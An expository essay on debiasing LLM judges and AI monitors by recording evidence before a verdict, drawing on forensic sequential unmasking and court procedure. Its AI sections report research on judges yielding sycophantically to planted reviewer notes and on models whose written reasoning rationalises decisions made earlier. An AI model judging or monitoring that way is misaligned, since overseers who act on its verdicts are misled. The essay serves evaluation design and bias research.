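# Separating observation from verdict in AI evaluators and monitors

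## What is separated, and how bias reaches a verdict

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score, compare or classify another model's output. Developers use judges to grade benchmark answers, sort content on live services and supply ratings for training newer models. A monitor reads the record of an AI agent's work and flags conduct that may be unsafe or dishonest. Both produce a verdict, meaning a final score, choice or classification, and people often act on it without looking at the work themselves.

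A verdict can change for reasons unrelated to the work being judged, such as an earlier score left in the prompt, a reviewer's remark, or the order of two answers. Forensic laboratories and courts have the same problem with people, and one of their remedies is to record observations before anyone judges them. In AI, this remedy can mean any of four changes. The judge can write its evidence before its verdict within one answer. The developer can split the work into separate model calls, one for observation and another for the verdict, which is called staged evaluation. The developer can hide the original material from the final call, so that it receives only the written observations. Or the developer can hide the biasing information from the call that makes the observations. These changes block different paths from bias to verdict and have different drawbacks, though people often speak of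 them as one technique.

### A judge, a database and a note

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a coding agent has moved 200 rows of data into a new database, and an LLM judge must decide whether it finished the task. The judge has the agent's full log and can query the database. Its prompt also contains a note that an earlier reviewer of this run thought the agent had failed. The note is wrong, since all 200 rows arrived.

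The task, the log and the database are the source material, meaning what the judge evaluates and whatever it needs to do so. The note is a biasing cue, which is information in the judge's context that should not change the verdict but may. Such cues can arise without an attacker. Brown and colleagues list remarks by human reviewers, labels from a cheaper first-pass model, and marking schemes that anticipate a particular failure. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) adds scores that persist from an earlier call, such as a tag on a revised draft or the judge's own previous rating.

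### Four names for the pull

Anchoring shifts a verdict towards a number or opinion the judge saw beforehand. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the classic demonstration, in which subjects watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Subjects who saw the wheel stop at 10 gave a median estimate of 25, while those who saw it stop at 65 gave 45. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. In the database case, anchoring could lead a judge that would otherwise have given 9 to give 6 because the note reads "earlier score: 3 out of 10".

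People can also anchor on their own partial work. Tversky and Kahneman also gave school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight, which is 40,320. Students who saw the numbers in ascending order gave a median estimate of 512, and those who saw them in descending order gave 2,250, because each group extrapolated from its first few multiplications. By analogy, a judge that writes down a provisional score halfway through its observations may anchor on that score.

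Sycophancy is agreeing with an opinion against the evidence because someone has stated it. For example, the judge queries the database and counts 200 rows, but still fails the run because the reviewer failed it. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts a response as sycophantic only if the model echoes a false claim on a question it answers correctly when the prompt is neutral. The neutral-prompt condition excludes cases where the model echoes the claim because it doesn't know the answer.

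A harder problem is that an opinion can be evidence. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a prompt meant to provoke sycophancy may contain valid information, so that changing the answer is a rational update. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) locates the fault in moving further than the opinion's evidential value justifies. For example, suppose the judge estimates from its own checks that there is a 95% chance the agent finished, or odds of 19 to 1. Suppose the reviewer worked independently and is right four times in five, whether a run has succeeded or failed. If the reviewer says the run failed, the judge should divide the odds by four, which leaves 4.75 to 1, or about 83%. The judge should be less sure but still pass the run. If the reviewer never opened the database and is no better than chance, the odds should not change.

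Motivated reasoning means gathering or reading evidence to support a conclusion already favoured. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes the goal of being accurate from the goal of reaching a particular conclusion. Kunda argues that people with a conclusion in view still try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and draw the conclusion only if they can find enough evidence to support it. Similarly, an AI judge that already favoured failing a run would search the log until it found a warning message, describe the warning as a serious defect, and fail the run on that ground. Kunda's definition requires a wish or preference about the outcome. For a language model, it is safest to use the term only for this pattern of search and justification, because the pattern alone does not establish that the model has such a wish.

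Confirmation bias is the broader category. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, defines it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways partial to existing beliefs, expectations or a hypothesis in hand, usually without awareness, and stresses that it occurs even when people have no stake in the answer. Its typical error is to ask only whether an observation fits the favoured hypothesis, and not how much more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false (the likelihood ratio). For example, a judge testing the hypothesis that the agent failed a migration might count a timeout warning in the log as confirmation. If successful migrations produce the same warning just as often as failed ones, the ratio is 1 and the warning is not evidence either way.

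A single flipped verdict is rarely enough to tell which of these caused it. For someone designing a judge, knowing where the note entered is often more useful.

### Two routes from the cue to the verdict

X is the source material and Z is the cue, here the note. The judge may write an evidence record E, which lists its observations, before it gives the verdict V. X feeds both the record and the verdict, and Z can too, so bias has two routes. On the indirect route, Z → E → V, the note changes what the judge writes down. The record lists three warnings but omits the row count, and the verdict follows from this one-sided record. On the direct route, Z → V, the record is sound ("200 of 200 rows present"), but the note overrides it when the judge gives the verdict.

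A developer who runs observation and verdict as separate calls can measure the two. Write P(a, b) for the share of finished tasks that the judge wrongly fails, where a is 1 if the note is in the prompt for the observations and 0 if not, and b is the same for the verdict. The total effect of the note splits exactly:

P(1,1) − P(0,0) = [P(1,1) − P(0,1)] + [P(0,1) − P(0,0)]

The right-hand bracket is the note's direct effect on the verdict when the record was made without the note. The other bracket is the effect the note adds by shaping the record. In an invented example, the judge wrongly fails 5% of finished tasks with no note, 25% with the note present only at the verdict, and 35% with the note present throughout. The note therefore adds 30 percentage points of error, 20 directly and 10 through the record. Keeping the note away from the observations would lower the error rate from 35% to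 25%, but the 20 points of direct effect would remain.

Experiments have found both routes in language models, though so far mostly in models answering questions rather than judging. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) put a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" before a question. They separated the hint's direct effect from the part carried by the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The written reasoning could carry part of the influence even when it never mentioned the hint. Searching a judge's record for references to the reviewer is therefore a poor test of whether the reviewer's note affected the record.

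Evidence for the direct route comes from inside the models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that a stated opinion enters a model's internal representation early in processing and then biases how the model retrieves its answer. A small set of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, transmits the opinion. Disabling those heads cut sycophancy substantially and left factual accuracy largely intact. Pushback without content, such as "Are you sure?", worked through different heads, which suppressed the model's original answer. A remedy built for explicit opinions may therefore do little against bare expressions of doubt.

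One weakness of the diagram is that it assumes the judge settles on a verdict after writing the record, when the decision may come earlier. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of reasoning models to predict whether a model would call a tool. In some cases it could do so before the model had produced any reasoning. When they pushed the activations towards the other choice, behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often rationalised the new choice. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) links the effect to difficulty. On MMLU, a set of broad exam questions, the final answer could be read from the internals of the reasoning model R1 well before the text revealed it. On the much harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the gap almost vanished (0.012,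 against 0.417 on MMLU, by the paper's measure).

The finding is not settled. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a failed attempt to find early answers in one reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. Just before the model first mentioned an option it would later reject, the classifier recovered that option 79% of the time. It recovered the eventual answer only 30% of the time, little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The paper does not present this result as contradicting the earlier work, which used a larger model and a longer window of text.

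Either way, if the note has already swayed the judge's verdict on an easy case, the judge may write the evidence to fit that verdict. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) therefore defines judging procedures by the information each model call receives, which a developer controls and can verify. It makes no claim about when the model decides.

### Which routes five designs leave open

The table compares five designs on that basis. It assumes that the note travels with the source material unless the design removes it.

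| Design | Through the record (Z → E → V) | Directly (Z → V) | Source visible at the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | No record exists | Open | Yes |
| Evidence, then verdict, in one answer | Open | Open | Yes |
| Two calls, source still visible | Open | Open | Yes |
| Evidence lock | Open | Closed | No |
| Masking until the judge has recorded its observations | Closed | Open once the note appears | Yes |

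Asking a judge to record evidence before giving a verdict blocks neither route by which bias can reach that verdict. It adds the route through the record, because a judge that writes no record can't be misled by a slanted one. Asking for evidence first can therefore reduce bias only if careful observation weakens the direct effect of bias on the verdict, which experiments would have to test. Splitting the work into two calls doesn't block either route by itself, but it lets the developer withhold information from one of the calls.

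An evidence lock withholds the source material from the final call, which receives only the record. The note can therefore affect the final call only if the first call copied it into the record or was influenced by it. Masking withholds the cue instead. In the version in the table, the developer reveals the reviewer's opinion only after the judge has inspected the database and committed its observations to the record. Forensic examiners call this order sequential unmasking. Kunda's review of experiments on people offers some support for intervening before the judge inspects the evidence. Telling subjects that they would have to justify their judgements reduced bias if they were told before seeing the evidence, but had no effect if they were told afterwards.

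A developer can also mask the cue permanently, which blocks both of its routes to the verdict. But then a correct note can never fix a judge's mistake, and somebody must first recognise the cue and be able to remove it. A reviewer's note is easy to delete, but an agent's own closing message, such as "migration complete, all checks passed", is harder to remove because it is also part of the work under review.

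### The price of an evidence lock

Hiding the source from the final call has a cost that no prompt can remove. Let Y be the truth about the run, finished or not. Under a lock, V depends on the run only through E. A basic theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

I(Y; V) ≤ I(Y; E)

where I, the mutual information, measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The proof takes two lines. The information that E and V jointly carry about Y can be expanded in two ways:

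I(Y; E) + I(Y; V | E) = I(Y; V) + I(Y; E | V)

Given the record, the verdict adds no information about the truth, so the second term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. A stronger model in the final call will interpret the record better, but it cannot supply a fact that the record lacks.

Suppose a judge assesses 100 migrations. The agent completed 50 correctly, lost rows in 30, and corrupted the dates in the other 20, though every row arrived. Anyone with access to the database can tell the three groups apart. But if the judge's first call records only the row count, the final call receives "rows missing" for 30 runs and "all rows present" for 70. It can't distinguish the 20 failures among those 70 from the successes. Its best policy is to pass the 70 and fail the 30, which gives the right verdict in 80 of the 100 runs. Knowing the correct verdict for a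 run takes 1.00 bit of information, of which the record provides about 0.40.

By the same figures, a lock would be worth having only if the direct route caused more than 20 errors, assuming the judge with full access would get every run right without the note. Even this threshold is too favorable to the lock, because the note can still slant the record.

The theorem sets only an upper limit, though, and real judges fall below it. Mutual information ignores how hard the information is to extract. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) notes that processing can reduce noise and make a computation tractable even though it creates no information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) formalize this idea in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. In their example, an encrypted message holds as much information in Shannon's sense as the plain text, but a reader with limited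 computing power can use only the plain text. Once the definition of information includes the reader's limits, processing can increase it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different measure, and adds that the order of the data also matters to a reader with limited computing power.

A good record of a very long log might therefore help a judge that would otherwise lose track of what the log contains. This supports writing the record more than it supports withholding the log, since a final call that sees both can use the record and check the log when something is missing. In Singh's direct test, locking lowered agreement with human preferences by four to six percentage points compared with asking for evidence in one answer. Singh treats lost information as only a plausible explanation, because the lock also added a call, froze the record and separated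 the stages.

### How to measure a better verdict

The simplest measure is agreement with a reference label, which is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the label. Brown and colleagues take their labels from programs that check whether the task was done, so a verdict that agrees with the label is correct. But Singh's labels are human preferences between two answers, and a judge can disagree with them without being wrong.

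Raw agreement also flatters. If 90 of 100 agents finished their tasks, a judge that passes everything agrees with the labels 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the judge matches the labels, and p_e is the share it would match by chance, given how often the judge and the labels use each category. The indiscriminate judge has p_o = p_e = 0.9 and a kappa of zero. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a widely used set of answer pairs, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement probably doesn't explain the whole gap. It would have to be about 71%, which is implausible for a balanced choice between A, B and a tie. The raw agreement figure also leaves out pairs that the human labellers called a tie.

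When a judge compares two answers, such as two agents' attempts at the same migration, swapping their positions should not change which one wins. Order inconsistency is the share of pairs where the swap changes the winner. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports rates of 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a small Qwen model and 76.2% for Llama3-8B on 1,120 pairs, all small or low-cost models. Inconsistency differs from position bias, which is a steady lean towards one position. A judge that chooses at random is highly inconsistent but has no position bias. Repeatable verdicts can still be biased. Norman and colleagues found two judges that gave nearly the same verdicts on every rerun but clearly leaned towards one position.

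The central measures for cues like the reviewer's note are two flip rates, which Brown and colleagues define by running the judge on each item with and without the cue. The harmful flip rate is the share of verdicts correct without the cue that become wrong with it. The helpful flip rate is the share of verdicts wrong without the cue that become correct with it. Huang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that a single overall flip rate hides this difference because it counts corrections and capitulations alike.

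The harmful flip rate is a share of the runs the judge got right without a note, and the helpful flip rate is a share of the runs it got wrong, so the two can't be compared directly. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 runs without a note, and the notes produce a harmful flip rate of 15% and a helpful flip rate of 30%. The judge loses 12 correct verdicts (15% of 80) and gains 6 (30% of 20), so its accuracy falls from 80% to 74% even though the helpful rate is twice the harmful one. The rates also need to be read together because, in Brown and colleagues' experiment, the note always contradicts the verdict the judge gave without it, so it is false whenever the judge was right and true whenever the judge was wrong. A judge that obeyed every note would score 100% on both rates, and one that ignored every note would score zero on both. A remedy that lowers both rates may therefore only have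 made the judge more likely to ignore notes. If the judge had become better at telling true notes from false ones, harmful flips would fall while helpful flips remained.

Some verdicts flip without any cue. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta of nine models on 14 judging tasks, found that verdicts changed 2% to 9% of the time when the researchers repeated the question, added a random string of characters or reordered the arguments. A harmful flip rate of 8% from a single run might therefore be mostly noise. Brown and colleagues reduce this noise by taking the majority of three runs in each condition. Huang and Zhang replay the same conversation with the challenging line deleted and subtract the flips that still occur.

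The choice of items matters as much as the control. In Huang and Zhang's tests on moral questions, a mildly worded opposing opinion moved models about 40 percentage points more on items where their answers already varied than on items they always answered the same way. So two studies can report very different flip rates for the same judge if one chose closer cases.

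## Forensic science: examining the trace before the suspect

Forensic examiners often compare a trace, such as a fingerprint or DNA left at a crime scene, with a reference sample from a known person. They need the reference sample, but seeing it can change what they see in the trace. Unlike the reviewer's note in the database case, which a developer could remove, the reference sample has to stay, so the laboratory can only choose when the examiner sees it.

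### The Mayfield error

In March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 200 people. Spanish police recovered a fingerprint from a bag of detonators and asked for help through Interpol. An examiner at the FBI Laboratory marked seven points on the print, places where a ridge ends or splits in two, and ran a computer search that returned 20 candidates. The examiner concluded that one of them, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield, had left the print. A second FBI examiner verified the match, and a unit chief agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May, and he spent two weeks in custody. A court-appointed expert also agreed with the match, but that same day the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to another man, Ouhnane Daoud.

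The Office of the Inspector General at the US Department of Justice (DOJ OIG) published *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* in 2006. Since the investigators knew that Daoud's finger had left the trace, they could check every feature the FBI had relied on. Ten points really did match both Daoud and Mayfield, which is unusual. The FBI examiners had then charted five more that did not exist on Daoud's finger. When DOJ OIG and its outside experts considered the trace alone, they found little or nothing to suggest a ridge ending or split at those five places.

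After seeing Mayfield's print, the first examiner also revised five of the seven original points, rereading three splits as endings and one ending as a split, and moving another point by one ridge. All five changes brought the trace closer to Mayfield's print. Daoud's print later showed that four of the five original readings had been right.

This is the indirect route from cue to verdict. DOJ OIG could measure the drift only because the computer search had required the examiner to code some points in advance. The examiner did not treat that early record as binding. He told investigators that he ignored the search coding during a comparison and looked at the trace afresh. FBI rules did not forbid this or require a fuller description of the trace beforehand. DOJ OIG recommended that examiners document the features they see in a trace before comparing it with anything. The FBI Laboratory moved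 towards such a procedure partly in response, according to *Biased and Biasing*, a review of bias in criminal investigations.

Circular reasoning was only one cause of the error. The examiners also trusted details as small as single pores, explained away a whole region of the print that did not fit Mayfield, and stood by the match when the Spanish laboratory reported a negative result in April. They did not know Mayfield was Muslim when they identified him, but DOJ OIG believed that learning this and other facts from the field investigation later made them slower to reconsider the match.

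It is less clear whether knowing the first examiner's conclusion biased the second examiner. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) treats that knowledge as a source of bias in the case. DOJ OIG found no compelling evidence for this, because the court's expert made the same mistake without any FBI colleague to defer to. But the court had asked that expert to review an identification the FBI had already made, so the expert's mistake is stronger evidence against deference to colleagues than against anchoring on the earlier conclusion.

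### Experiments on examiners

In *Sequential Unmasking* (2008), a group of scientists and lawyers including Krane and Ford proposed a procedure for keeping suspects' profiles away from DNA analysts. When critics asked whether examiners were biased, the group defended the proposal partly with two small experiments.

In the first, from 1984, Miller gave three forged cheques to 12 people trained in document examination, four of whom already worked for police agencies and were qualified to testify in court. Six received handwriting from a single suspect, along with potentially biasing information about the case. Four of them wrongly named the suspect as the forger, one was undecided and one correctly excluded the suspect. The other six received handwriting from three suspects and no such information, and all six correctly excluded all three suspects. The difference is large for such a small study,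 but Miller changed both the case information and the number of suspects. Quigley-McBride and colleagues note that showing examiners a line-up of samples makes them more conservative, so the line-up may account for part of the improvement.

In the second study, from 2006, Dror and Charlton had six qualified fingerprint experts judge pairs of prints again with case details, such as a suspect's verified alibi. The experts abandoned 5 of 24 earlier matches and 1 of 24 earlier exclusions. Some of those six changes, which were 12.5% of the decisions, are probably ordinary inconsistency. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a separate study in which fingerprint experts who examined the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time.

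In a published reply to Krane and colleagues, the document examiner Brent Ostrum reviewed the eight studies they had cited and found mixed support for the claim that context can bias judgments. The group had cited two of the studies as confirmation, but one found no effect of context on how 48 forensic science students read fingermarks, and the other found no statistically significant bias among 180 mental health experts assessing insanity pleas.

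A more recent experiment avoids some of these problems. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), participants compared an unknown perpetrator's face with three candidates that a search had supposedly returned. The researchers assigned a history of similar crimes, or a high computer match score, to candidates at random, so that the faces themselves could not explain any effect of these labels. Participants rated a face as more like the perpetrator's when it had either label.

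Quigley-McBride and colleagues list studies with similar results across 16 forensic fields. One is *Subjectivity and bias in DNA mixture interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011), which tested expert analysts in DNA analysis, a field with a reputation for objectivity. The list is good evidence that context can bias examiners, including experts, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens in casework, because Quigley-McBride and colleagues chose studies that had found an effect.

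### Sequential unmasking for DNA

DNA analysts look for alleles, the variants a person carries at particular places in the genome. A sample from a crime scene may mix several people's DNA or contain too little to show every allele. When a faint signal could be an allele or noise, an analyst who knows that the suspect carries that allele has a reason to call the signal real. If the suspect has an allele that doesn't appear in the results, the analyst can say that the test failed to detect it.

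The procedure proposed by Krane and colleagues makes the analyst settle such questions first. A case manager, who knows the case, passes information to an analyst, who doesn't, in this order:

1. The analyst interprets the crime-scene sample alone. The analyst records its alleles, the number of contributors and the likelihood that the test missed something, and lists which alleles would include or exclude a person.
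2. The case manager reveals the profile of anyone whose DNA the analyst would expect to find, such as the victim of a sexual assault. The analyst works out what the remaining contributor's profile could be and updates the list.
3. Still without any suspect's profile, the analyst calculates how common the matching profiles are in the relevant populations.
4. Only then does the analyst see the suspects' profiles and check them against the list.

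The third step keeps the statistics from overstating the evidence. Suppose one person in 1,000 would meet the recorded criteria. If the analyst would also have excused a missing allele after learning that a suspect lacked it, more than one person in 1,000 could have matched, and the reported figure would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The analyst still receives information the work requires, such as the material a stain was on, which can determine how to extract the DNA. Krane and colleagues cite cold hits, in which a laboratory interprets a sample before it has any suspect, as evidence that the masked steps are feasible.

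### Limits on changing the record

Sequential unmasking lets analysts freely revise their first interpretation after seeing the reference sample, provided they document the changes. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, consider this too loose because documentation makes a biased change visible but does not prevent it. They would still allow revision, since a reference sample can alert an examiner to a real oversight.

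Dror and colleagues' procedure, Linear Sequential Unmasking (LSU), has the examiner analyse and document the trace and state a level of confidence in that analysis before seeing the reference sample. After that, the examiner can revise the analysis only within limits, which each laboratory chooses. A laboratory could cap the number or proportion of changes, or let examiners add features but not delete them. It could also tie revision to confidence, so that examiners may revise tentative judgements fairly freely but need a colleague's blind review to change confident ones, or may not change them at all. Many low-confidence judgements about a trace would also serve as an early warning, and several examiners could then analyse it independently and agree on a description before any of them saw the reference.

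In the Mayfield case, a rule against deletions would have stopped the examiner from rereading the five original points, but not from adding the five features that did not exist. A cap would have caught both kinds of change if it counted additions. The effect of the confidence rule is unknown because the examiner never recorded how certain the first seven points were.

A strict cap would also obstruct much correct work. In *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners’ markup between Analysis and Comparison*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014) gave 170 practising examiners 22 pairs of prints each. The software withheld the reference print until the examiner had marked up the trace. The examiners still added or deleted points in 90.3% of the identifications they made, and every examiner revised some markings. These changes need not reflect bias, because aligning two prints takes time and draws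 attention to areas the examiner may have passed over.

In the study's only wrong identification, the examiner made extreme revisions, adding almost all the corresponding points after seeing the reference print. One case can't establish a threshold, but it suggests that a laboratory would do better to send heavily revised identifications for a second look than to restrict all revision tightly.

The procedure may also have side effects. When examiners had rated a trace as good enough to exclude people but too poor to identify anyone, and the reference print came from the same finger, they still made an identification in 26% of cases. In an earlier study by the same team, which did not require examiners to mark features, the figure was 1.8%. Marking may have encouraged these identifications, though the two studies could have differed in other ways. Because all 170 examiners marked the trace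 first, the results can't show whether doing so prevented any errors.

### When there is no suspect's sample

A pathologist or a digital investigator often has no reference sample to hold back. In 2021 Dror and Kukucka therefore published an expanded version, LSU-E, which orders all the information in a case by three criteria. Quigley-McBride and colleagues describe biasing power as how strongly an item inclines the analyst towards a particular conclusion, objectivity as how little its meaning depends on who interprets it, and relevance as how central it is to the task. The analyst starts with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A pathologist would therefore examine the body before anything else (*Evaluating the validity of testimony*), and a detective would watch the camera footage before reading what eyewitnesses said (*Biased and Biasing*). LSU-E is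 also meant to reduce noise, the inconsistency between examiners that appears even without a biasing cue.

The 2022 worksheet turns the criteria into ratings from 1 to 5. For each item, the user notes where it came from, rates its biasing power, subjectivity and irrelevance, explains the ratings, and writes down how to limit any harm. High ratings mean that the analyst should see the item late or never. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest ratings for common items, including these:

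| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trace itself | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A suspect's reference sample | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Rankings from a fingerprint database search | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's decision on the same material | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| The suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The second row shows why one score isn't enough. The worksheet lets laboratories choose their own cut-offs, above which an analyst never sees an item. But a laboratory that withheld everything with a biasing power of 4 would withhold the suspect's fingerprint, making comparison impossible.

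Another examiner's decision gets a 5 for irrelevance, even though a competent colleague's opinion is usually some evidence of the truth, because the second examiner's job is to provide independent corroboration. A court weighing all the evidence would want both opinions, but the second is less useful if it partly repeats the first. Whether an opinion is relevant therefore depends on the task of the person receiving it, and the same question arises for an AI judge that sees an earlier reviewer's note.

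The designers also filled in a worksheet for the Mayfield case. Under their plan, one analyst would have run the database search and shuffled the candidates, and another would have compared the prints without knowing the computer's ranking. The second analyst would have seen the ranking only after making an initial decision, and would have had to justify any resulting change.

The published ratings are the designers' own judgements, based on the studies they collected. When CSAFE, the American research centre that funded the work, announced the worksheet, it invited laboratories to join the "initial testing", so they could adopt the worksheet before anyone knew how well it worked.

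### Does unmasking improve accuracy?

Experiments show that context biases examiners, but this does not establish that receiving information in a particular order protects them. Few studies have tested that directly, and one of the clearest found no benefit. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) asked 308 people to assess the risk that a fictitious man convicted of rape would reoffend. The participants, most of whom had no experience of such assessments, first applied a short standardised risk scale and then decided how closely their final assessment should follow its score.

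One group saw only the facts needed for the scale. A second group also saw irrelevant details about the case before applying the scale. A third saw the same details after applying the scale but before making the final assessment, as a sequencing rule would require. The irrelevant details pulled the second group's assessments away from the score, and the data were about 23 times as likely if the details biased people as if they did not. Delaying the details made no detectable difference, and the data were about six times as likely if sequencing had no benefit as if it had one.

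The design helps to explain the result. A standardised scale leaves little room for irrelevant details to distort the score, and the researchers told every participant the correct score. In all three groups, therefore, the details could hardly affect the final assessment indirectly, through the record. They could still affect it directly in the two groups that saw them, because both groups saw them before making that assessment. Sequencing could have helped only if applying the scale first made people less willing to depart from it, and it did not. The trial is thus good evidence that an untainted record does not protect a later judgement from a cue seen before that judgement is made. It provides little evidence about whether sequencing protects the record itself, which is where the main failure in the Mayfield case occurred.

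In a critique of the trial, Kukucka and Quigley-McBride object that LSU-E would exclude irrelevant information instead of delaying it, that real assessors never learn the correct score, and that the design could not show how people's thinking had changed. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, reply that exclusion is often impossible in forensic psychology, where experts have little guidance on what counts as relevant and, in Germany, must by law make a case-specific assessment. They gave everyone the correct score so that all participants started from the same point. They accept that this made the task less realistic, and that future trials should use experts and test the other parts of LSU-E, such as documenting each change.

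The procedure may already affect trials. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which mock jurors gave more weight to an expert who had followed steps to reduce bias. If those steps do not make experts more accurate, the extra weight is undeserved.

### Objections and replies

The entomologist Jeffrey Wells, who shared the worry about bias, replied to Krane and colleagues that nobody knew how often it affected DNA analysis, so laboratories that adopted the procedure would not know whether it had done any good. Ostrum went further and advised against any remedy until research had established the problem, in case the remedy turned out to be worse. Krane and colleagues answered that the tendency to see what one expects is among the best-documented findings in psychology, that other sciences routinely use blind procedures, and that criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt.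 They concluded that those who doubt the danger should carry the burden of proof. This is a reasonable argument for acting under uncertainty if the remedy is inexpensive and does little harm. It does not answer Wells's objection, because a laboratory that adopts the procedure without measuring its errors will still not know whether it works.

Krane and colleagues say their proposal would have virtually no cost. Yet it calls for a case manager as well as an analyst, and they foresee that laboratories may have to reorganise to stop information leaking from one to the other. A large laboratory could make these changes more easily than an examiner who works alone.

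The more serious drawback is that the examiner can lose necessary context. Freeman and Strömmer's *Re: Letter to the Editor* (2021) discusses the death of George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer killed by kneeling on his neck. To avoid bias, the pathologist chose not to watch the widely circulated video before the autopsy, which found fentanyl and heart disease but no obvious injury to the airway. Freeman and Strömmer argue that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are the starting point for investigating it, and that nobody should hide them from the pathologist at any stage. Dror and Kukucka had themselves used the case to show that withholding some information can impede an investigation, so the two sides disagree mainly about how to tell which information to withhold.

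Freeman and Strömmer propose a counterfactual test for whether the identities of the people involved are influencing a conclusion. The investigator keeps the physical facts but changes the identities, imagining a large Black man who kneels on the neck of a slight, handcuffed white woman until she stops moving. If the investigator would now call the death a homicide and leave the fentanyl out of the cause, the identities were influencing the original conclusion and the investigator should disregard them. The video passes this test because what it shows about the restraint matters whoever the people are. The test is weakened by the investigator's knowledge of the real case, since they must guess how they would have judged the altered one. Researchers can test an AI judge more directly by running it separately on each version.

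The case manager raises a similar difficulty, because they must see everything to decide what the analyst may see, and their expectations can shape the selection. Quigley-McBride and colleagues ask users to write down the reasons for their ratings, so that others can at least challenge them. The approach works best where experts already agree on what the task requires, as they largely do for fingerprints but do not for the risk of reoffending.

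All these procedures control when the examiner sees information as well as the order in which the examiner writes. An examiner who could see both prints from the start could still complete the form for the trace first, and it would look the same as one completed under sequential unmasking, even though the suspect's print could have influenced every entry.

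## Courts: finding the facts before deciding the case

Courts also separate facts from judgement. Some of their procedures control what the decision-maker knows, as sequential unmasking does, while others control only how the decision-maker sets out the decision. Suppose a pianist sues a driver over a road accident that ended the pianist's career. The court must decide whether the driver was speeding, whether that caused the accident, and how much compensation the driver owes. It needs to know about the lost career to set the compensation, but sympathy for the pianist could lead someone to decide that the driver was speeding, even though the loss is irrelevant to that question.

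### Four ways to divide a case

When a US federal judge hears a case without a jury, Rule 52 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the judge to state findings of fact separately from conclusions of law. The judge might find that a driver was doing 45 miles an hour in a 30 mph zone, and then conclude that the driver was negligent. By then the judge has heard the whole case, and the rule doesn't prevent the judge from choosing a winner first and drafting the findings afterwards. The cue can therefore still affect the verdict by both routes. Virginia CLE's guide for lawyers, *Trial Briefs, Findings of Fact, and Conclusions of Law* (2023), gives the rule three purposes. Only one of them, helping the trial judge decide, could make the original decision less biased. The other two are fixing which issues count as settled in later lawsuits and helping courts of appeal.

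A jury normally announces only who wins and how much they receive. Under Rule 49 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can instead ask for a special verdict, in which the jury answers written questions of fact and the judge applies the law to the answers. This largely prevents the jury from finding that the driver kept to the speed limit and awarding the pianist money anyway. But the pianist's lost career can still influence the jurors' answers, because they know about it and can often guess which answers would lead to a payment.

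The judge can also ask for both a general verdict and written answers, and compare them. If the answers are consistent with each other but contradict the verdict, Rule 49 lets the judge enter judgment according to the answers, send the jury back to reconsider, or order a new trial. If the answers also contradict each other, the judge must either send the jury back or order a new trial. The judge can use this comparison to detect a verdict that departs from the jury's own findings, but not findings that the jury has adjusted to match its verdict.

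A third procedure is to split the trial. Under Rule 42, a federal judge can order separate trials of separate issues to avoid prejudice, among other reasons. The jury could decide whether the driver was liable before it heard anything about the pianist's career. This closes both routes for the question of liability. It goes further than sequential unmasking, in which the examiner sees the reference sample before reaching a conclusion. But it works only when the jury can decide the earlier question without the prejudicial material.

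Finally, the judge can exclude material altogether. The Federal Rules of Evidence allow this even for relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. Exclusion closes both routes as long as the jurors never learn of the material, but they may read about it in the press, or hear a witness mention it before the judge tells them to disregard it. Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), in *Jury Decision Making*, reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries and found that both pretrial publicity and inadmissible evidence consistently affected decisions. Telling jurors to ignore something is therefore a poor substitute for withholding it. In a trial without a jury, the judge deciding the case may also have to look at the material to rule on whether to exclude it, which is the same problem the forensic case manager has.

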